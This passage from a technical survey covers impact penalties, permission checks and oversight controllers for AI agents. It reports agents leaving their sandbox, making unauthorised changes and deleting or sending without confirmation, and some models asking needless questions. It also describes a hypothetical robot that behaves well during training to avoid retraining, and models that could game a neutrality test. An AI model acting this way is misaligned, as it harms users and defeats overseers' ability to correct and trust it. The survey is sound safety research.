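
#### Websites and customer service

The larger experiment used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on sandboxed websites. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B were each tested on four sites. On three of the sites, effective empowerment and average discounted reward rose together, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relation, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited did worse.

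Qwen's results on the copy of Reddit show how the score can mislead. In about 40% of its runs, the model left the sandbox for outside addresses, mostly the real Reddit. Its actions led to many different pages, so its score was high even though it performed badly on the tasks. The high score is an error if the score is meant to measure ability. Someone monitoring the agent might still find it useful, because they would want to know that the agent had left the sandbox, but visiting a page usually does no damage.

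τ-bench tests agents that answer customers and change their bookings or orders through tools. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 on the airline tasks, in the same order as their rewards. On the retail tasks, the order was reversed. All three models failed nearly everything there, and the smaller ones made up many different invalid tool calls. Each invalid call produced a different error message, so the agent's actions had a measurable influence on the text that followed. They had none on anybody's order.

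In a final test, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find and enter the username and password. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when given a memory of its previous step. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. This is the best evidence that the estimator can find important steps that nobody listed, because it was given no information that logging in was important.

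Logging in increases what an agent can do. AUP counts this kind of change, while relative reachability in its usual form ignores it. The increase isn't damage in itself. The agent needed the login for its task, but the score would have been the same if it had broken in.

### When equal influence hides a loss

Subtracting the agent's current empowerment from its empowerment under the baseline does not always give a valid impact penalty. The swap of sushi for a vase that Krakovna and colleagues describe is a counterexample.

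Suppose the agent could have moved the sushi to any of four places. In a predictable world, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. After the swap, the sushi is gone, but the agent can move the vase to any of four places. Its empowerment is still 2 bits, so a penalty based on the change in empowerment is zero. Relative reachability counts the four lost states with sushi, out of eight in all, so its undiscounted penalty is 4/8, or 0.5.

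Similarly, an assistant in an office might delete four customer records and create four blank ones, each of which it can open and edit. It would have as many options as before, but the customers' details would be gone.

Effective empowerment has the same problem because it also reduces everything the agent can influence to one number. Varying the prompts doesn't help, and neither would rewarding the agent for high empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a reward would encourage interference, since an agent that stops people from eating the sushi keeps more options for itself.

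The small models on τ-bench had influence without changing any orders, but a policy can also do damage without having influence. A policy that deletes the whole mailbox on every run has no effective empowerment at that moment. For a language-model agent, effective empowerment is therefore better evidence of where its choices matter than of whether they do harm.

### Checking actions against permissions

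Another approach counts the changes that the user didn't allow, rather than measuring options. SABench, the benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, does this using the agent's record of tool calls.

Each task comes with a starting state, a set of conditions for success, and a list of the changes that the user has authorised. After a run, a program takes every successful call that changed something and notes the tool, the action, the item, the fields changed and whether anyone outside the workspace can see the result. It ignores searches and failed calls. It then replays the changes on a copy of the starting state to check whether the task succeeded. Separately, it compares them with the list:

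$$\text{unauthorised changes} = \text{changes made} \setminus \text{changes allowed}$$

The allowed changes include marking an email as read when the agent has also replied to it, moved it or otherwise dealt with it. The check uses no language model or human judge, so anyone can reproduce the result from the record.

In one task, the user writes, "Please respond to the client's urgent API timeout complaint email." The ticket system has an open ticket about the same complaint, but the only change on the authorised list is a reply to the client. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and also commented on the ticket. A test of the final result would have passed them, whereas the check counts the comment as unauthorised.

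The rate was 15.2% for all runs and 12.8% for runs that met the goal, but the second figure comes mostly from ambiguous requests. For these requests, the list is empty and the model should ask a question first. They also have no success condition, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. Without the ambiguous tasks, the 12.8% falls to 4.1%. This is a fairer estimate of how often an agent does its job but also does something else, and it is still high for an assistant that handles many requests a day.

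Models with almost the same success rate differed in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%. When the item belonged to a series or thread, or had related items in another tool, the rate of unauthorised changes was about 21 to 22%, roughly twice as high as in the other tasks.

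Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes but also asked the most unnecessary questions, in up to 17.3% of the tasks with a clear request. As with impact penalties, an agent can score well by doing too little, so evaluations need to count unnecessary questions separately.

#### What the list of permissions costs

Impact penalties were supposed to spare designers from listing side effects. Designers still have to list permissions, but that list is shorter. They write down what the task needs, and everything else counts against the agent, so nobody had to foresee the comment on the ticket. In the room with the vase, the corresponding rule would be that the robot may change only its own position.

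Someone still has to write this list for every task, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without knowing the program's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times, and in all six disagreements it would have allowed a change that the program did not. The overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6% when only changes visible outside the workspace count. An impact penalty doesn't require anyone to decide what is permitted, but the choice of auxiliary rewards and baseline can affect the result just as much.

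The count doesn't measure how serious a change is. A stray comment and a cancelled series of meetings each count as one unauthorised change. The check also doesn't evaluate wording, so an authorised reply that promises the client a refund would pass. It covers only what the tools record, so it would miss a contract that a colleague cancels after reading the reply.

### Labels on tools

Labeling each tool takes less work than writing a list for each task. Besides its read-only and destructive labels, the Model Context Protocol lets a provider mark a tool as safe to repeat or as interacting with the outside world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that many have labels but that the labels are too coarse to specify what a call does.

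The paper proposes more detailed declarations. Every tool belongs to one of four types: it only computes, reads data, changes data in a way someone can later correct, or does something irreversible. Sending an email belongs to the last type because the recipient may already have read it, even though the only change to the sender's mailbox is a new message. Each tool also declares which items it reads and changes, such as a specific calendar event.

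A program can then replay a record of calls and check three rules. The user must have confirmed every destructive call, the agent must not repeat a change when doing so would create a duplicate, and the agent must have read the current data before changing it. The program needs no list for each task and no judge. In the paper's main test, it found 94 cases where the base model deleted something or sent a message without confirming with the user.

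These labels capture part of what relative reachability measures, whether a call can be undone, but not how much the call makes unreachable. Deleting a draft and deleting a year of correspondence can be the same call with different arguments, so a label has the same weakness as the simple unreachability penalty, which is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A label also can't reflect circumstances. A deletion is harmless if there is a backup, and a correctable change may become permanent if nobody notices it in time.

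### What each method needs, detects and misses

| Method | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability or AUP, calculated exactly | States or auxiliary rewards, a simulator, and the values of the best policies | Lost options, including those nobody thought to protect | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Repair test (Dokme and colleagues) | A known mistake and an environment that can restore its state | Whether a correction exists | Harm that nobody has identified as a mistake |
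| Effective empowerment (Song and colleagues) | Many recorded runs, preferably with varied goals | Actions that affect what happens later, such as logging in | Damage the policy always does, and losses offset by new options |
| Permission check (*Task Success Is Not Enough*) | A record of tool calls and a list of allowed changes for each task | Any recorded change outside the list | Severity, harmful wording, and effects outside the tools |
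| Tool labels (*Small agents should know what their tools do*) | One accurate declaration for each tool | Irreversible calls without confirmation | The wrong target, and how much a call destroys |

These methods can give very different results for the calendar assistant. Suppose the user types "cancel Sam on Friday", meaning Sam Ortiz, and the assistant cancels either that meeting or the one with Sam Lee without asking. The permission check flags either cancellation because the request was ambiguous, and a rule based on tool labels flags it because the user hasn't confirmed the deletion. If the assistant cancels Lee's meeting, the repair test may show that it can rebook the room until noon, but only once somebody has noticed the mistake. If the assistant always cancels the first Sam it finds, its effective empowerment at that step is zero, whichever meeting it cancels.

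Only the penalty based on the user's own options, with a refusal as the baseline, distinguishes the right cancellation from the wrong one, but it requires predicting what the user would have done. The other methods don't need this prediction, but they need further information to tell the two cancellations apart.

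## Using the score to train, select or audit

An estimate of impact does not by itself change what a clone does. A developer can retrain the clone on the estimate, use it to choose among the clone's proposed actions, or use it to compare finished policies before deploying one.

### Training on the penalty

Behavioural cloning makes the recorded actions more probable. If a developer added the impact of each recorded action to the training loss, nothing would change, because that impact is a fixed number whatever the clone learns. The penalty has to apply to actions that the clone itself would choose. For a single decision, this gives the loss

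$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{porter}}\big[\log \pi(a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[d(a)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning. Training can lower the second term, which ordinary cloning lacks, by changing what the clone does. In a task with many steps, this requires running or simulating the clone, which is effectively reinforcement learning.

In the three-state room, the porter goes from A (start, vase whole) to B (goal, vase whole) nine times in ten, and otherwise to C (goal, vase broken). The scaled AUP penalties are 0.104 for B, 0.714 for C and zero for staying in A. With λ = 5, the clone that minimises this loss breaks the vase 2.5% of the time. Raising λ to 20 cuts this to 0.7%, but the clone then stands still in 56% of runs, which the porter never did.

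The developer could instead leave the loss unchanged and weight each recorded step by $e^{-\lambda d}$. With λ = 5, ordinary cloning on the weighted steps produces a clone that breaks the vase about 0.5% of the time. The clone never stands still, because the porter never does in the recordings. The developer needs penalties only for the recorded steps and can calculate them before training. But if the porter broke the vase every morning, the recordings contain no better behavior to copy.

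#### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that adding an impact penalty to the training loss achieves much. He distinguishes failures of *outer alignment*, where the designers train on an objective that isn't what they want, from failures of *inner alignment*, where the trained model pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. An impact penalty changes the training objective, so it does little about a model whose aims differ from that objective.

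Suppose a robot cares only about reaching the door quickly, but has worked out that its developers retrain robots that break things. It therefore walks round every vase during training. Its penalty is already low, so increasing the penalty weight λ would correct almost nothing, and the robot may still break vases after training.

Hubinger also doubts that penalties help much with outer alignment. He argues that a penalty would have to cover basically everything people care about to make a badly chosen objective safe, and then it is unclear what the penalty adds.

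Matthew Barnett's *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* gives the obvious reply to such critiques, that nobody meant impact penalties as a complete solution. This is fair, but it does not solve the problem of the robot's own aims. Turner largely concedes that problem, and has written that he valued the research mainly for clearing up confusion about what impact and power are.

A better answer to the objection about outer alignment came from a participant in a forum discussion of impact measures, who argued that optimising a slightly wrong utility function might be catastrophic, whereas slightly wrong auxiliary rewards would probably not cause a similar error. In experiments by Turner and his colleagues, AUP tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when that reward was not in the auxiliary set.

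Krakovna accepts that an impact measure needs some information about human preferences. On AXRP (2021), she discussed water spilling into a swimming pool, which probably doesn't matter if the water is ordinary but might if it is special in some way. She thought it would be difficult, or perhaps impossible, to tell such cases apart without knowing what people care about. But designers can supply that knowledge when they choose what the measure describes or how it weights different options. Elsewhere she has suggested that the test is whether designing an impact measure is easier than learning human values in full. It probably is easier when the concern is vases, records and meetings.

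Hubinger allows one exception to his argument. A different loss may change which model training finds most easily, and that model might happen to have better aims. He is sceptical because it seems hard to know whether this has worked. But if Turner is right that reward mostly reinforces habits, a penalty normally changes what the model becomes. In October 2024 Turner suggested a modest use of this kind, in which AUP, with value estimates from a language model, would train agents to check with the user before doing anything highly impactful, though he added that perhaps one could just ask them to do so.

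### Reweighting a finished policy

A developer who can't retrain a policy may still be able to change how often it takes each action. The aim is to lower the expected penalty while keeping the policy close to the original, $\pi_0$. If we use KL divergence to measure the distance between them, the new policy π should minimise

$$\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\,d(a) + \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

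Because $\lambda d(a)$ equals $-\log e^{-\lambda d(a)}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\lambda d(a)}} = \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$$

with

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\lambda d(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{-\lambda d(b)}$$

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best choice is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each original probability by $e^{-\lambda d}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

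This gives λ a meaning that it lacked for a clone. It now sets how far the developer will let the policy depart from its usual behaviour to avoid one unit of impact, instead of converting impact into units of reward. If one action's penalty exceeds another's by 1/λ, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 2.7.

For the clone that breaks the vase one time in ten, λ = 5 gives

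$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-5\times 0.714}}{0.9\,e^{-5\times 0.104} + 0.1\,e^{-5\times 0.714}} = \frac{0.0028}{0.5390} \approx 0.005$$

The chance of breaking the vase falls from 10% to about 0.5%, the same as for cloning from weighted demonstrations. A clone that always breaks the vase doesn't change, because its other actions have probability zero, and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Giving the clone a small chance of standing still provides an alternative that the method can make more likely.

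| λ | Breaks the vase one time in ten | Always breaks it | Always breaks it, with a 1% chance of standing still added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 100% | 7% |

The method works best on a policy that is already mostly careful. The more likely the clone is to take a bad action, the larger λ has to be, and a large λ will suppress useful actions too.

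A language model has too many possible actions to list, but the developer can sample a few candidates and choose among them with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\lambda d}$. If the clone in the room proposes four candidates and λ is 5, the chance of breaking the vase is 0.7%. In one run in 10,000, all four candidates break the vase, so it breaks whichever one is chosen.

Reweighting also amplifies any fault in the penalty. Suppose a clone has no incentive to interfere, but takes the sushi off the conveyor belt in 1% of runs and otherwise lets the person eat. If a starting-state baseline makes the penalty for letting the person eat 0.5 higher than the penalty for removing the dish, reweighting with λ = 5 raises the removal rate to 11%.

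#### Harm that comes several steps later

When a task has several steps, the penalty for the next action is not enough. Suppose a clone turns left or right with equal probability. Turning left has no penalty, but it leads into a passage where the clone always knocks over a vase, with a penalty of 0.7. Turning right has a penalty of 0.1 and incurs no further penalty. If we reweight each step by its own penalty with λ = 5, the clone turns left 62% of the time, so it breaks more vases. Inaction rollouts don't prevent this, because they assume that the clone stops after turning left and so never reaches the vase.

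The weight for an action therefore has to include the cost of what the policy will do afterwards. For a task with a fixed number of steps, we can work backwards from the end, where the future cost is zero:

$$F(s) = -\log\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,d(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[F(s')]\big)$$

$F(s)$ is the lowest total of weighted penalties and divergence achievable from state $s$ onwards, and $s'$ is the next state. The reweighted policy multiplies the original probability of each action by the exponential in this formula, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the weight for turning left falls to $e^{-3.5}$, the weight for turning right stays at $e^{-0.5}$, and the clone turns left 4.7% of the time.

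The calculation assumes that the reweighting will continue at later steps. If the clone sometimes avoided breaking the vase in the passage, the reweighting would make it do so more often, and turning left would be less dangerous than it was in the clone's past runs. For an agent that works through text and tools, $F$ is as hard to estimate as the auxiliary values.

### Adjusting λ while the agent works

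The formula for reweighting doesn't determine λ. Overman and Bayati propose a way to adjust it from experience, in a method they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step, an agent has a set of candidate actions, one of which is a cautious baseline action $a_0$. A *primary score* $U(s,a)$ rates how much the agent favours each candidate. A group of evaluators, the *overseers*, also give each candidate a score, $q_i(s,a)$. The penalty has the same form as AUP's:

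$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent takes the candidate with the highest $U - \lambda_t\Delta$, with ties going to the baseline. Someone then observes whether the action did any harm, as a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the controller updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With both at 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps cancel one harmful one.

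#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss so far equals α plus $(\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. The average can therefore stay above α only if λ keeps growing. But there is a level, $\bar\lambda$, above which the penalty outweighs every advantage in primary score and the agent always takes the baseline action. That action does no harm by assumption, so λ then falls again. If λ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the result is

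$$\text{average loss over the first } t+1 \text{ steps} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{\eta + \bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses. It may be loose at first. For example, with $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, the bound would be 16% after 100 steps and about 6% after 1,000.

The proof requires the baseline to be harmless in every situation and someone to observe the loss. The first condition is hard to meet for a calendar assistant that loses both meeting rooms when it refuses. Delays in reporting losses and random noise that averages out to zero each add a term that shrinks over time, but a detector that consistently misses some kind of harm can permanently shift the long-run rate by up to the size of its error.

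Another condition is that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero. If all the overseers give "cancel the meeting with Lee" the same score as a refusal, its penalty is zero. If its primary score is also higher than the refusal's, no value of λ can make the refusal score higher overall. Each harmful cancellation then raises λ, which suppresses harmless actions that have a penalty but does not lower the cancellation's score.

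Overman and Bayati also prove a version in which only harmful actions need a positive penalty. If the smallest penalty for a harmful action is κ and the largest advantage in primary score is $B$, then a λ of $B/\kappa$ is enough. This version is more realistic because it allows harmless actions to have no penalty, but someone still has to check that no harmful action has zero penalty, as doing nothing does.

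The controller also lowers λ after harmless steps. A long run of them can push λ below zero, and the rule as stated would then favour actions because they differ from the baseline. A floor at zero prevents this without weakening the bound. The target is still an average over many steps, so one disaster in a thousand steps would satisfy a target of 5%. Overman and Bayati are therefore right that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

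#### Results in text games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text-based choose-your-own-adventure games that covers 13 kinds of unethical behaviour, such as deception, stealing and physical harm. A player usually has about five actions available. In Overman and Bayati's experiment, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each action a primary score from 0 to 10 for its strategic value. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as five overseers, which scored the actions for harm prevention, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Overman and Bayati ran two games for 100 steps each, with ten random seeds.

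The last column of the table is a rough yardstick that does not come from their paper. It gives the expected reward from choosing at random between the baseline and the agent's preferred action, with the probabilities set to produce the same violation rate. This assumes that reward and violations change in proportion.

| Game and method | Violation rate | Reward | Reward expected from random mixing |
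|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone*, always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 44.6 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 46.2 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | |
| *Pendragon Rising*, always the baseline | 0% | 250 | |
| Target 5% | 6.1% | 316 | 288 |
| Target 10% | 8.2% | 332 | 301 |
| Target 15% | 12.0% | 343 | 324 |
| No penalty | 30.0% | 435 | |

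The violation rates came close to their targets, much closer than the theorem guarantees after 100 steps. The loosest target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but even that target reduced it by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. The method did better than random mixing in five of the six cases, although in four of those five the advantage was smaller than the variation between runs.

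The games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that number. The baseline player's violation rate is therefore 0% by definition, even when every option involves a theft. Sonnet both played the games and labelled the violations, under different prompts. An action with two avoidable violations would have a loss of 2 by the paper's formula, although the theorem assumes that losses never exceed 1.

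Overman and Bayati compared their controller, which adjusts the weight λ, against a fixed λ in a gridworld where the overseers' scores were true attainable values. The agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid and harms any animals in the square it enters. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent's total reward was 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed weight, at nearly the same rate of harmful steps, about 23%.

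In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjustable agent harmed fewer animals than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). Over both runs it harmed slightly more, 116 against 107. The controller's loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so harming ten counted the same as harming one.

#### Using it without a primary score

The method still needs $U$, which a clone doesn't have. The logarithm of the clone's probability for each action could replace it. The rule then picks the action with the highest $\log\pi_0 - \lambda\Delta$, which is the most probable action under the reweighted policy.

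The guarantee also depends heavily on the clone. If the clone never stands still, its log-probability for the baseline action is minus infinity, and no finite λ makes the baseline win. Suppose we give the clone that always breaks the vase a 1% chance of standing still, and use the scaled AUP penalty as Δ. The baseline then wins once λ reaches 6.4. With λ starting at zero and both α and η at 0.1, the clone would go through 72 rooms and break 72 vases before it first stood still. The guarantee allows for this because its extra term is large at the beginning. Starting with a high λ would save the vases but keep a careful clone idle for longer.

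#### Do arbitrary scores still measure impact?

If each $q_i$ is an attainable value, Δ is AUP's penalty without the scaling. If $q_i$ is a rating of honesty, Δ measures how much the action's apparent honesty differs from the baseline's. An insult might receive a large penalty even though nobody loses any options, while quietly deleting an archive might receive almost none. In their summary for non-specialists, Overman and Bayati describe the combined scores as a measure of how risky an action looks, which is more accurate than calling them a measure of impact.

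The absolute value also loses its original justification, which was to discourage an agent from gaining power. This method penalizes an action even when it is more honest than the baseline, and it is hard to see what danger that guards against.

The match between targets and results doesn't help settle the question. Suppose the overseers gave each action in each situation a fixed random number. Every action other than the baseline would almost certainly have a positive penalty, so the guarantee would hold, and λ would rise until the agent took the baseline action often enough. Good overseers let the agent do more useful work at a given rate of harm, so the comparison with random mixing is the more relevant evidence, and it is only mildly encouraging.

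Arbitrary scores have an advantage over random auxiliary rewards. Krakovna has warned that a measure with no information about human preferences may depend mostly on things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. An overseer instructed to look for broken promises will ignore such things, but somebody first has to think of including broken promises in the instructions.

### Comparing finished policies

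In an audit, the developer runs each policy without changing it and compares the policy impact scores. All the policies need the same starting situations, baseline, auxiliary rewards and discount factor. A policy that does nothing scores zero, so the audit should also report how often each policy completed its task.

The comparison takes many runs when accidents are rare. Under scaled AUP, a clone that breaks the vase 10% of the time has an expected first-step penalty of 0.165, and one that breaks it 5% of the time has 0.134. Single runs vary between 0.104 and 0.714, so each clone needs about 220 runs before the expected difference is twice its standard error. The comparison would also miss a clone that is careless only outside the tested rooms.

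Summing penalties can also put policies in the wrong order. Under AUP, the clone that paces between A and B had a higher total penalty than the one that walks into the vase. Their largest single penalties, 0.107 and 0.714 respectively, rank them correctly. But a policy that does its damage in many small steps would look harmless by its largest penalty, so both figures are worth reporting.

If the developer keeps making new clones and deploying whichever scores lowest, this selection will favour clones that happen to exploit the penalty's faults, just as reweighting favours actions that exploit them.

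#### The spread across objectives

Hubinger suggests a different use for the numbers behind AUP, which is to check whether a system serves some objectives better than others. Suppose that a recommendation system is excellent at increasing clicks, which are easy to specify, and poor at improving readers' understanding, which is hard to specify. Even if the system always does what people ask, the people who want clicks will gain an advantage over the people who want understanding.

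His measure applies to an optimisation procedure $f$, which takes an objective $y$ from a set $Y$ and returns a policy for it:

$$\text{neutrality}(f, Y) = \text{stdev}\big\{V_y(f(y)) - V_y(\text{no-op}) \;\big|\; y\in Y\big\}$$

For each objective, we calculate how much better the procedure does than a policy of doing nothing, then take the standard deviation across objectives. A procedure is *value-neutral* in Hubinger's sense if this standard deviation is close to zero, however large the changes are. AUP instead adds up or averages the sizes of the changes.

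A prompted language model fits this definition well, with the prompt as the objective. Suppose one assistant raises a user's success at three goals by 0.4 each, and another raises it by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average change is 0.4 for both, but the spread is 0 for the first and 0.36 for the second.

Hubinger's first version kept AUP's absolute values, but he removed them after Turner pointed out that they didn't belong. With absolute values, a procedure that raised half the objectives by 5 and lowered the rest by 5 would have had a spread of zero, rather than the spread of 5 that signed changes give.

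The measure is less useful for a clone, which does the same thing whatever the objective. In the three-state room, a clone that always breaks the vase changes the totals for being in A, B and C by −9, 0 and +9, compared with standing still in A. A clone that always walks to B and spares the vase changes them by −9, +9 and 0. Both have a spread of 7.3, even though only one breaks the vase.

We could instead measure the spread of what a perfect planner could attain after the clone's first step. The spread is 0.9 for going to B and 5.0 for breaking the vase, so it distinguishes the two clones. But a fire that lowered every total by 9 would have a spread of zero, so a low spread is no evidence of low impact. An audit for damage still needs the average.

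The choice of objectives also affects the result. A reader commenting on Hubinger's proposal pointed out that some objectives, such as maximising the number of perpetual-motion machines, will never show any change, so including them makes every capable procedure look uneven. Even a perfect planner in the three-state room has a spread of 4.2, because doing nothing already satisfies the objective of staying in A.

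His later version, in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, replaces the gain in value with the rank of the chosen actions among all possible actions for each objective. A perfect planner ranks at the top for every objective, so its spread is zero. This makes hard and easy objectives comparable, but someone has to estimate the ranking.

Hubinger listed several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the value of a whole policy across situations that have not yet occurred. A commenter added that a model with its own aims might recognise the test and behave neutrally only during it. Hubinger replied that the measure should apply to the algorithm inside the model, not to its outputs, but agreed that a model that plans ahead could still try to deceive the test in this way.
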